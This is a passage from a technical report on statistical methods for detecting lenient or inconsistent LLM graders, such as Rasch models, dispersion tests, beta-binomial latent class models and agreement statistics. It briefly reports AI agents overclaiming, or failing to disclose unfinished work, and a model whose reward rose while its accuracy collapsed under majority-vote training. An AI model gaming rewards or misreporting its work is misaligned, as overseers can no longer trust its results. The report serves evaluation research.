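If three graders had equal approval rates, Q would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. A higher Q is evidence that the rates are not all equal, but it doesn't identify which grader is responsible. The evaluator therefore runs McNemar's test on each pair, using a stricter significance level to allow for the three comparisons. If X alone approves 40 outputs and Z alone 10, McNemar's statistic is 18. If Y alone approves 20 and Z alone 30, it is 2. X differs from Y and Z, which are hard to tell apart.

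Both tests assume that the outputs are independent of one another, so several answers to one prompt again count for less.

If the graders cannot all mark the same outputs, perhaps because each call is expensive, the evaluator can assign outputs to graders at random. Each grader's outputs will then have the same θ on average, and the standard error accounts for chance imbalances. Without random assignment, the comparison can miss a large difference in leniency. The hypothetical graders A and B from the first section had almost identical approval rates, although A was far more lenient, because B received better outputs.

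Random assignment is less precise than having both graders judge the same outputs. If X and Y had each judged a different 500 outputs and approved 87% and 79%, the standard error of the gap would be 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 when they judge the same ones. Each grader would need to judge about 1,040 outputs to match the precision of the paired comparison.

### Severity in the Rasch model

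In practice, graders often mark overlapping but different sets of outputs, on a scale of several points and against several criteria. The many-facet Rasch model, which educational researchers developed for exam markers, can handle all of this at once. It explains each score by the quality q of the output, the severity s of the grader and the difficulty d of the item, which may be a question or a scoring criterion:

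ln[ P(score k) / P(score k − 1) ] = q − s − d − t_k

The left side is the log-odds of a score of k rather than the score just below it, and t_k is the extra difficulty of that step. With only two possible verdicts there is only one step, so its extra difficulty can be included in d, and the log-odds of approval are q − s − d.

Severity is therefore a grader's tendency to give lower scores than other graders would to the same output on the same item. On an item with difficulty 0.5, a grader with severity 0 has an 82% probability of approving an output of quality 2 and an 18% probability of approving one of quality −1. For a more lenient grader, with severity −1, these probabilities are 92% and 38%.

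Graders don't all have to mark the same outputs, but the sets they mark must overlap enough to connect them. If graders X and Y both mark some outputs, and Y and Z both mark others, the model can compare X with Z through Y.

The model gives each grader one severity for all outputs, a strong simplification that misses differences in how a grader scores particular outputs or qualities. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted it to the scores that 17 open language models gave to 1,600 news summaries, and separately to scores from eight people. They then measured the gaps between the actual scores and the predicted ones. The largest gaps for the language models were mostly in different cases from the largest gaps for people (rank correlation 0.09). The language models' gaps were largest in scores for whether a summary was consistent with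 its source article.

The model also assumes that all graders distinguish quality equally well. A grader that approves 85% of outputs regardless of quality would therefore receive a low severity, as if it were a discerning grader with a low threshold.

### Graders with similar correlations and very different severity

The largest test of severity among AI graders is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preprint based on more than 110,000 calls to language models. Twelve AI judges each scored the same 977 Brazilian student essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, though the only evidence for that timing is the author's own records. The study measured severity using existing human scores as the zero point.

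| Judge | Average score compared with people's | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The full panel's correlations ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56, but its average scores spanned 219 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, but their average scores differed by about 149 points.

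Correlation cannot detect such differences because it measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Adding a constant to all of one grader's scores leaves it unchanged. Suppose people give three essays 400, 550 and 700, and a judge gives them 500, 650 and 800. The correlation is 1, but with a pass mark of 600, people pass one essay and the judge passes two.

Only one of the 12 judges was more lenient than people. On a second collection of 1,400 English essays, all 11 judges tested were stricter than people. Two trained people scored each essay, and their averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. This exaggerates the difference, because 11 judges will naturally have a wider range than two people. Measured by standard deviation, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

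A judge that is strict on average can still be lenient towards weak work. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people had and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Some of this is an artefact, because people had marked some of the lowest-scoring essays too harshly. To check for this on the English essays, Sunkavalli sorted them by one human rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with those of the other rater. The pattern held on two of the four essay sets, was absent on one and reversed on the fourth.

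Severity also depended on the instructions. Rewording the Portuguese scoring guide hardly changed the judges' order from strict to lenient, but rewording the English one changed it considerably. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a judge that was strict on one task or under one prompt will be strict on another.

### When a new version changes the threshold

The same 12 judges included five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider. All five changes shifted severity by more than chance could explain, even after allowing for five comparisons:

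| Change of model | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Two of the newer models were more lenient and three were stricter, and the direction varied even within the Claude Sonnet line. Someone who replaced Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 halfway through a project would have seen the quality of the essays appear to fall by 133 points. All the judges ran on one hosting service, so changes in how it serves the models could explain part of the shifts.

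Agreement with people, as measured by quadratically weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that this standard measure would not detect such shifts. Unlike correlation, kappa is partly sensitive to severity, but a change in kappa does not show whether the new judge is more lenient or stricter.

Having both versions score the same fixed set of outputs is more informative. In simulations with the audit's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting the smallest shift took about 100. Pass-or-fail verdicts carry less information than scores, so they require larger sets. If two versions disagree on 14% of outputs and their approval rates differ by 8 percentage points, as with X and Y above, McNemar's test needs about 170 outputs to detect the difference 80% of the time.

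### Estimating graders and models together

Usually the evaluator's main interest is in the models that produced the outputs, and the graders are only a means of comparing them. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a way to study both at once. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Their method uses generalised linear models, a family of statistical models that includes ordinary regression and can also predict approvals or scores. For approvals, a simple version is

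ln[ P(approve) / P(reject) ] = β₀ + β₁·G + β₂·M

where G is +1 for an AI judge and −1 for a human one, and M is +1 for outputs from one model and −1 for outputs from another. The difference between the graders is 2β₁, and the difference between the models is 2β₂.

With invented values of β₀ = 1, β₁ = 0.4 and β₂ = 0.3, the approval rates would be:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 85% | 75% |
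| Human judge | 71% | 57% |

The AI judge is more lenient, but both judges rank the first model higher. Extra terms can capture leniency towards only certain outputs, such as long ones or those from the judge's own model family. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short introduction to the method, explains that it also works for numerical ratings and counts of mistakes.

Dubois and colleagues use a hierarchical version when there are many graders. It assumes that leniency varies around one average among AI graders and around another among human graders. Estimates based on few verdicts move towards their group's average, which makes them less erratic. The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

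The evaluator can also choose in advance a margin below which differences are ignored. Dubois and colleagues mention 0.18 on the log-odds scale as a common choice, which is about 2.3 percentage points when the approval rate is near 85%. That margin may be too wide for a leniency test. If only 10% of the outputs are bad and all the extra approvals go to them, a 2.3-point rise in the approval rate means a 23-point rise in the false approval rate.

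All the paper's examples use simulated data, in which the AI graders happen to be stricter than people. The examples show how the method works but are not evidence about real graders.

### Relative leniency and anchor graders

The comparisons above measure only how severe graders are relative to one another. In the Rasch model, adding 1 to the quality of every output and 1 to the severity of every grader leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Strict graders marking excellent outputs can therefore produce the same data as lenient graders marking mediocre ones. The analyst has to choose a zero point, for example by setting the panel's average severity to zero.

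The choice of zero point can decide which graders appear lenient. In Sunkavalli's audit, the average judge scored the Brazilian essays 88 points lower than people did. Six of the 12 judges would count as lenient if the zero point were the panel's average, compared with one if it were people's scores. The order of the judges and the distances between them would not change.

The opposite error, missing a lenient grader because the others are just as lenient, is more dangerous. Jain and colleagues tested 14 judges of code feedback, and most of them approved more than 75% of the invalid feedback. A typical judge would have looked normal if compared only with the others.

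More elaborate models have the same limit. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) studied seven judges of text and images with a relative of the Rasch model. It estimates both the thresholds at which a judge moves to a higher score and how sharply the judge distinguishes quality, so it could in principle tell whether a judge has low thresholds or is poor at distinguishing quality. They point out that the quality scale can shift freely until the analyst fixes it, which they do by assuming that average quality is zero.

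Choi and colleagues then compare each judge's quality estimates with people's. They suggest that if the two sets have a similar spread but are far apart, the judge is systematically more lenient or stricter. This is doubtful because the estimates are assumed to average zero. If a judge raised every score by one grade, that assumption would pull its estimates back to the centre, and the leniency would appear as lower thresholds. The thresholds are hard to compare too, because some judges never use the lowest scores.

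The usual remedy is to add an anchor, a grader whose strictness is already known, and have it mark some of the same outputs. People are the most common choice. In the audit, using human scores on 100 essays to correct each judge's average reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160, and using just 10 essays reduced it to 167. But this correction makes a judge only as strict as the people it is compared with. The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites that correct practice exams, with no record of who gave them.

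Correcting the average can also create leniency at the pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite originally wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judging by the human scores, and wrongly passed 1%. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The correction moved Nova Lite's threshold but did not make it better at telling good essays from bad ones. At least 56% of the essays deserved to pass, so at most 44% deserved to fail, and the corrected judge must have passed more than a third of those.

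A known-strict AI grader is a cheaper anchor, but it can make good graders look lenient. AceMath-7B-RM, the mathematics reward model described earlier, approved only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. On a set where half the answers are correct, it would approve about 31%. A perfect grader would approve 50% and look far too lenient by comparison. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the anchor approves correct answers as well as how often it approves wrong ones. Testing a grader on known-bad outputs avoids this problem because it requires no comparison with another grader. Some label-free methods instead try to estimate absolute error rates from the pattern of agreement between graders.

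## Repeated judgments of the same output

An evaluator can also call a single grader several times on each output. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the verdict may change from one call to the next. The evaluator can learn something about the grader from the pattern of these changes, and collecting it requires no human labels.

### Testing whether approval depends on the output

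Suppose the evaluator calls a grader N times on each of C outputs, and k_i is the number of calls that approve output i. If the grader's approvals ignore the output, every call has the same probability p of approving, and all the counts follow one binomial distribution. The dispersion statistic measures whether the counts vary more than that:

X² = Σ (k_i − Np)² / ( Np(1 − p) )

where p is the share of all calls that approve. If approval really ignores the output, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is C − 1.

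In an invented example, a grader judges 100 outputs ten times each and approves in 85% of the calls:

| Approvals out of 10 | Outputs expected if approval ignores the output | Outputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 9 | 35 | 0 |
| 8 | 28 | 0 |
| 7 | 13 | 0 |
| 6 or fewer | 5 | 20 |

Of the last 20 outputs, ten received five approvals each and ten received none. X² is 1,025/1.275, or 804. It would exceed 123 by chance only 5% of the time, so the grader's approvals clearly depend on the output.

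Dividing X² by the number of outputs gives 8.0, so the counts vary about eight times as much as the binomial distribution predicts. This ratio equals 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same output. Here ρ is 7.0/9, or 0.78.

The chi-square approximation is poor when the grader rarely rejects anything. A safer method is to shuffle all the verdicts among the outputs many times, recalculate X² each time, and count how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the original.

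A large X² shows that the grader reacts to something in the outputs, but not necessarily to their quality. A grader that approved every output longer than 200 words would also produce a very large X², and judges are known to react to length, format and tone. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and should change when a small edit alters that quality. The dispersion test cannot distinguish reactions to quality from reactions to other features.

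The test also shows little about a grader that gives the same verdict on all N calls for an output. Every count is then 0 or N, and X² equals C × N, so the test only confirms that the grader approves some outputs and rejects others.

### High, even approval is ambiguous

A good grader produces a small X² and a high approval rate on a set with no bad outputs, so this pattern doesn't prove that a grader approves outputs regardless of quality. Suppose one grader approves 95% of the time whatever it reads, while another approves 95% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. If calls are independent and every output is good, the approval counts for both graders follow the same binomial distribution, so no number of further calls would distinguish them.

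On a set that the evaluator knows to be mixed, the two graders look very different. If half the outputs are bad, the rubber stamp's counts still follow one binomial distribution, but with ten calls the other grader's counts vary 7.5 times as much. In general, the ratio is

X²/C ≈ 1 + (N − 1)·[ θ(1 − θ)J² + V ] / [ p(1 − p) ]

where J is the acceptance gap and V is the variance in approval probability among outputs of the same quality. V cannot be negative, so a small ratio means that J must be small too:

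J² ≤ (X²/C − 1)·p(1 − p) / [ (N − 1)·θ(1 − θ) ]

This can expose a grader that counting approvals would miss. Suppose half the outputs are good and the grader approves half the time. A perfect grader would also approve half the time, so the count alone can't show that the false approval rate (FAR) is above zero. But if the ratio is only 1.2 after ten calls per output, J is at most 0.15. Since FAR = p − J·θ, the FAR is at least 43%, leaving aside sampling error.

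The X² test can't detect the most worrying case, a grader that approves every output on every call. Then p = 1, the counts have no variance, and X² is zero divided by zero. A single call per output would already reveal the problem if the outputs are known to be bad, and if their quality is unknown, ten unanimous approvals are no more suspicious than one.

### Estimating error rates from the counts

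A more ambitious method tries to estimate FAR itself from the counts, using a latent class model. The model assumes that each output belongs to one of two hidden classes, good or bad, and that the grader has a different approval probability for each. Such models usually combine several graders, but they also work with repeated calls to one. In the literature, ε₀ is the false approval rate and ε₁ is the false rejection rate, which is 1 − TAR.

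If calls are independent once the true quality is fixed, the probability of k approvals in N calls is

P(k) = C(N, k)·[ (1 − θ)·ε₀ᵏ(1 − ε₀)ᴺ⁻ᵏ + θ·(1 − ε₁)ᵏ·ε₁ᴺ⁻ᵏ ]

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k calls from N. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the outputs, and fitting the model means finding the θ, ε₀ and ε₁ that make it largest.

The method works because good and bad outputs produce different clusters of approval counts. With ten calls, ε₀ = 0.3 and ε₁ = 0.1, the counts for bad outputs cluster around 3 and those for good outputs around 9. The positions of the clusters give the error rates, and their relative sizes give θ. The model also gives the probability that each output is good. If θ is 0.6, an output with six approvals has a 31% chance of being good, although a majority vote would approve it.

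Estimating the three unknowns requires at least three calls per output. Three calls have four possible approval counts, whose probabilities must add up to one, so they provide three independent pieces of information, while two calls would provide only two.

Even then, two different answers fit the data equally well. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" turns θ = 0.6, ε₀ = 0.3 and ε₁ = 0.1 into θ = 0.4, ε₀ = 0.9 and ε₁ = 0.7 without changing any predicted count. The usual solution is to assume J > 0, meaning the grader approves good outputs more often than bad ones. This rules out the second answer, where J is −0.6.

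Zhang and Martinez (2026) point out in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* that this assumption still allows a very lenient grader. In their study, the small model Gemma-3-1B approved 79% of wrong answers and still had a J slightly above zero. A majority vote requires the stronger assumption that the grader is right more than half the time on good outputs and also on bad ones. If a grader has a FAR of 70%, a majority vote over nine independent calls would approve 90% of bad outputs, more than a single call would.

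### Why repeated calls are correlated

The binomial model assumes that every bad output has the same chance of approval. In practice, a grader may nearly always approve a convincing wrong answer and nearly always reject a clumsy one. Repeated calls do not average out the mistaken approvals, because the same model reads the same text each time and only the random choice of words in its response differs.

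Zhang and Martinez measured this with seven open models, which judged whether responses to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. The researchers took 150 responses from VerifyBench, a benchmark with human labels, and 100 from a harder version. Each model judged each response ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. On the easier set, the correlation between verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Four of the models show the range with the benchmark's standard prompt:

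| Grader | Correlation ρ | Independent verdicts that ten calls are worth | Limit with unlimited calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.80 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.14 |

The researchers calculated these correlations separately for correct and incorrect responses, then pooled the results. Separating the two groups requires labels, but it matters because an accurate grader approves nearly all correct responses and rejects nearly all incorrect ones, so its verdicts on a mixed set are highly correlated even if its errors are independent.

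Correlations this high also limit the dispersion test. With ten calls and a ρ of 0.50, the variance of the counts is 5.5 times what the binomial distribution predicts, even among outputs of the same quality. The upper bound on J is then too loose to be very useful. It would be tight only for a grader whose verdicts are close to random, and none of these seven graders fit that description.

The graders' own ratings of how difficult each judgment was explained little of the correlation. They accounted for at most 35% of the excess variance, and for less than 15% in four of the six models where the comparison was possible. Most models rated nearly every judgment as easy.

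Grading more outputs is therefore usually more useful than grading the same outputs more times. This can differ for human raters, who may hold different views. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons between models based on human ratings of offensive and toxic text. They found that 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few, and that on a fixed budget it could be better to collect as many as 100 ratings per item on fewer items.

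### How the binomial model hides leniency

Ignoring the correlation can make a lenient grader look nearly perfect. Suppose that 60 of 100 outputs are good, and that a grader always approves those 60 and 28 of the 40 bad outputs, and always rejects the other 12. With ten calls per output, 88 outputs get ten approvals and 12 get none. The binomial model fits these counts best if 88 outputs are good, 12 are bad, and the grader never makes a mistake, even though the grader's true FAR is 70%.

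Zhang and Martinez found this error in all 42 of their combinations of model, prompt and test set. In every combination, the binomial model's 95% interval for FAR excluded the value calculated from human labels. The binomial model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates each time, by a median of 0.31.

### The beta-binomial model

Their remedy is to let each output have its own approval probability. For bad outputs, these probabilities follow a beta distribution with mean ε₀, and for good outputs, one with mean 1 − ε₁. The counts then follow a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions:

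k ~ (1 − θ)·BetaBin( N, ε₀s, (1 − ε₀)s ) + θ·BetaBin( N, (1 − ε₁)s, ε₁s )

where s = (1 − ρ)/ρ. The error rates keep their meaning, and ρ is now the correlation between two verdicts on the same output once its quality is fixed. When ρ = 0, this is the binomial model again.

A higher ρ makes unanimous approval of bad outputs much more likely. If ε₀ is 0.3 and calls are independent, fewer than one bad output in 100,000 would receive ten approvals out of ten. With ρ = 0.75, about 17% would, and another 55% would receive none. The beta-binomial model can therefore account for mistaken unanimous approvals.

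The additional unknown means that the model needs more calls. Zhang and Martinez proved the following:

- If ρ is already known, three calls per output are enough.
- If ρ is unknown, at least four calls are necessary, but four are not always enough.
- Five calls are enough for almost all values of the four unknowns.
- If ρ = 1, no number of calls is enough, because every call repeats the first one.

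In their example with four calls per output, two different graders produce exactly the same distribution of counts. One has ε₀ = 0.15, ε₁ = 0.10 and ρ = 0.50, on a set where half the outputs are good. The other has ε₀ = 0.38, ε₁ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.71, on a set where a quarter are good. Even with unlimited outputs, the evaluator could not tell whether the FAR was 15% or 38%. A fifth call per output would distinguish the two.

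The new model's intervals contained the true values far more often:

| | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true FAR, easier set | 0 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Intervals containing the true FAR, harder set | 0 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Average width of the interval, easier set | 0.04 | 0.53 |

But an interval 0.53 wide covers more than half of all possible values. For example, an interval from 10% to 63% would show that a grader exceeds a 5% tolerance but leave its actual FAR very unclear. Much of the improvement comes from making the intervals wide enough to reflect how little information ten correlated calls provide.

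Seven of the nine misses on the harder set occurred where J was zero or negative. In these cases, the graders had no reference answer and approved wrong responses more often than correct ones. The model's assumption that J > 0 was false, and this could not be detected from the counts.

High correlation remains a problem even when the model's assumptions hold. In a simulation with 250 outputs and ten calls to each, the two error rates added up to 0.25. At a correlation of ρ = 0.75, the beta-binomial model underestimated this total by 0.10 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 56% of the time. At ρ = 0.90, it underestimated the total by 0.19. Doubling the number of calls hardly helped. The simulation used a different fitting method from the benchmark study, so the coverage figures are not directly comparable. However, with the standard prompt, six of the seven graders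 had a correlation above 0.7.

The model is also least reliable for the graders that are most important to catch in a leniency test. When J was above 0.8, its estimate of the true pass rate θ was off by 0.03 on average. When J was below 0.2, the average error was 0.34, and the model ranked good outputs above bad ones no better than chance.

For graders with a J of about 0.16, adding true quality labels for five to seven responses reduced the average error in θ from 0.29 to 0.03. This overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose responses whose mix of good and bad was close to that of the whole set. They advise estimating J from a small labelled sample before trusting the label-free model. They also caution that their correlations come from one type of task and may differ elsewhere.

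### Nearly identical verdicts

A grader can make the same mistake every time, although evaluators often take consistent verdicts as a sign of a good grader. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) reports consistency that is hard to interpret. Four language models answered yes-or-no questions about whether each of 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements had followed its instructions, such as staying within a word limit or using a motivational tone. Across 90 runs at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, average agreement was above 99% for every group of questions. It was 100% on six of the seven questions about the style of the career statements.

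Shergadwala asks whether judges this consistent are evaluating the text or just defaulting to "yes". The study can't answer this because it did not measure accuracy. If the texts nearly always followed their instructions, accurate judges would also say "yes" nearly every time.

The judges' explanations were much less consistent than their verdicts. When they checked the word limit for performance reviews, the most common group of matching explanations covered only 19% of runs, mainly because the judges gave different word counts. Shergadwala interprets this as the judges inventing evidence to support their verdicts. That may be right, but inconsistent counts do not prove that the judges said "yes" by default. If the limit is 200 words, counts of 185 and 192 both justify a "yes", and a judge could estimate the length badly and still be right. A fairer test would include texts well over the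 limit.

### The kappa paradox

Raw agreement can be high just because a grader nearly always gives the same verdict. Statistics such as Fleiss' kappa try to correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P_a − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P_e = p² + (1 − p)²

where P_a is the share of pairs of calls that agree and p is the overall approval rate. For yes-or-no verdicts, with the same number of calls on each output, this κ equals the correlation calculated from X² at the start of this section. The dispersion test and kappa are therefore two ways of using the same information.

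Kappa can be low despite high agreement when approval is nearly universal, a problem known as the kappa paradox. Suppose a grader judges 1,000 outputs twice, approving 985 both times, rejecting 5 both times, and changing its verdict on 10. Agreement and the approval rate are both 99%, so P_e is 0.9802 and κ is only 0.49. In Shergadwala's study, one question about the wording of a headline had 99.8% agreement and a κ of 0.52.

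Gwet's AC1 avoids the paradox by calculating chance agreement differently. For two possible verdicts,

AC1 = (P_a − P_e′) / (1 − P_e′), with P_e′ = 2p(1 − p)

In the example with 1,000 outputs, P_e′ is 0.0198 and AC1 is 0.99. For the headline question, AC1 was 0.996. Shergadwala prefers AC1 and treats the low kappa as a statistical artefact.

For detecting leniency, though, the low kappa is informative. When the example grader rejects an output on one call, it rejects the same output on the other only half the time, and its rejections are the only sign that it distinguishes between outputs. AC1 is high despite these inconsistent rejections because the grader approves most outputs on both calls. A grader that approves everything would have an AC1 of 1, the highest possible score.

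Kappa is undefined for that rubber stamp because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Shergadwala set kappa to 1 in such cases, which is reasonable as a measure of agreement but also gives a rubber stamp a perfect score. Evaluators should report the approval rate beside either statistic and keep cases with no variation separate.

### Flip rates

Other graders are noticeably less consistent, even with every setting fixed. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how often a judge changes its verdict when the model version stays the same and the temperature is 0. The flip rate of an item is the share of pairs of calls that give different verdicts. If a judge approves in k of N calls, this is

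flip rate = k(N − k) / [ N(N − 1)/2 ]

In a pilot study, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to each of 50 prompts ten times. The average flip rate, meaning the share of pairs of calls that disagreed, was 6.4%. The judge gave the same verdict in all ten calls on 40 of the prompts. On the other 10, the flip rate averaged about 32%.

The full study used ten candidate models and found average flip rates of 4.9% and 5.3% on two benchmarks. The rate varied by judge, from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud services process many requests together, but did not test this. For Gemini, the errors mostly averaged out, and the same models ranked at the top in every run.

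These judges were choosing between two answers, often of similar quality, while Shergadwala's were answering simple questions about one text. That probably explains much of the difference in consistency. Randomness settings also affect consistency. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges running at a temperature of 1.0 had average flip rates near 14%. Many questions had no flips, while the verdicts on a few were close to random.

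Leniency can lower a grader's flip rate without making the grader more accurate. For approve-or-reject verdicts, the average flip rate equals 2p(1 − p)(1 − κ), where p is the approval rate and κ is the chance-corrected agreement between repeated verdicts. A grader that approves 99% of outputs at random therefore has a flip rate of about 2%, which is lower than the 5% of a discerning grader that approves half the outputs and has a κ of 0.9.

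Flip rates are more useful for deciding how far to trust an individual verdict. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had been open about leaving work unfinished. The researchers repeated 774 of these judgments eight times, and 91.1% were unanimous. They conclude that random variation in the judge did not create their main result. Repeated calls can't show whether the judge was right.

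### Consistent graders can be consistently wrong

For example, a judge that always prefers the first of two answers will give the same verdict every time, so its repeatability is perfect even though it ignores quality. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls this the consistency-bias paradox and describes judges with repeatability above 0.95 and a severe bias towards the first answer.

Consistency also depends on how the evaluator runs the grader. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges, the temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores. Lowering it to 0 made the judges more consistent but moved their average scores by no more than 9 points out of 1,000, so a lenient judge would still be lenient. Averaging repeated scores also reduces random error but leaves the judge's bias in place.

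### Three misleading reliability statistics

Some statistics from educational testing estimate reliability from a single round of marking, without repeated calls or correct labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested three of these statistics on answers of known quality.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Zhu often replaced a missing claim with a similar but incorrect or irrelevant sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided whether each claim was present. Its replies were usable for 180 of the answers. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its errors were lenient.

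The first statistic, KR-20, measures whether the items on a test tend to rise and fall together:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) · [ 1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s² ]

where K is the number of checklist items, p_j is the share of answers approved on item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Someone might take 0.52 as a poor mark for the judge, but a perfect judge would have received almost the same value.

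KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's actual error rate of 4.7%, it ranged from 0.01 for answers of similar quality to 0.68 for answers of very different quality. The judge's errors can also raise or lower KR-20, depending on where they fall. If they had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have been about 0.47, but they clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised it to 0.52. The close match with the perfect judge was therefore partly a coincidence.

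The other two statistics concern pass-or-fail decisions. The dependability index, Φ(λ), compares how far answers' underlying scores are from the pass mark λ with how far their observed scores are:

Φ(λ) = average of (underlying score − λ)² / average of (observed score − λ)²

It lies between 0 and 1, so people can easily mistake it for the probability of a correct decision. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is a probability, but of agreement rather than correctness. It treats the ten checklist items as a sample from a larger set and estimates how often a decision based on those ten would match one based on the whole set.

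Zhu calculated both statistics for the judge and for a perfect judge:

| Pass mark | Judge's actual accuracy | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), perfect judge | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

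Both statistics are well below the judge's actual accuracy, and at pass marks of 4 and 5 both are higher for the lenient judge than for the perfect one, so neither varies reliably with leniency.

Zhu also withdrew an earlier claim about dispersion. He had taken the extra variance in total scores as evidence that verdicts on different checklist items depended on one another, but then realised that the dispersion ratio was only another measure of a correlation already built into his model.

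He recommends calculating any such statistic on the correct labels as well, to see what a perfect judge would get, and reporting the false approval and false rejection rates for each checklist item. In his data, 5 of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those five might remove much of the leniency. Without labels, an evaluator can still reword the judge's instructions and measure how much its decisions change. Unlike repeated calls with one prompt, this tests how sensitive the judge is to wording, but it does not measure how often the judge approves bad answers.

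## Approvals of different answers to one question, and during training

A grader that makes the same mistake on every call looks consistent no matter how often an evaluator repeats it. Its mistakes may show up when it judges several different answers to the same question. If the question has only one right answer, a grader that approves two different answers must be wrong about at least one.

### Answers that cannot all be right

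Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question eight times. Four answers are 42, two are 41, one is 40 and one is 39. The grader approves all of them except 39. The evaluator doesn't know which answer is right, but can try each possibility in turn:

| If the right answer is | False approvals | Bad answers | FAR on this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| 41 | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| 40 | 6 | 7 | 86% |
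| 39 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| none of these | 7 | 8 | 88% |

At least three approvals are false and the FAR is at least 75%, whichever answer is right.

The general version is elementary arithmetic. Let A be the number of approvals, R the number of rejections, and M the largest number of approvals that any single answer received. At most M approvals can be right, so at least A − M are false. The grader rejected at most R bad answers, because it rejected only R answers in total. Therefore

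FAR ≥ (A − M) / (A − M + R)

In the example this is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

A bound from one question applies only to that question, so the evaluator should add up A − M and R over many questions before dividing. Suppose a model answers 100 questions eight times each and the grader approves 700 of the 800 answers. If the most-approved answers to the 100 questions received 550 of those approvals, at least 150 approvals are false, and the FAR over the whole set is at least 150/(150 + 100), or 60%.

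The check needs questions with only one right answer and a reliable way to recognise that answer in different forms. If four samples give 1/2 and three give 0.5, an evaluator who treats these as different answers will wrongly count three false approvals by a perfect grader. Ordinary programs are too unreliable at matching answers to be used without checking. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common mathematics checkers recognised between 54% and 95% of answers that had been rewritten without changing their value.

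The bound holds whether or not the most common answer is right, but it cannot detect a wrong answer that all the samples share. If all eight samples give 41 and the grader approves them all, A − M is zero, even if the right answer is 42. Shared mistakes are common on hard questions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong on 26% of the questions in MATH-500, a standard test, and on 73% of the questions in AIME 2024, a harder competition.

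Some training methods have no answer key, so their grader rewards each answer that matches the most common one in its group. Such a grader would always pass this check, because it never approves two different answers to a question. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where the accuracy of a model trained this way fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward went up.

### Groups approved in full

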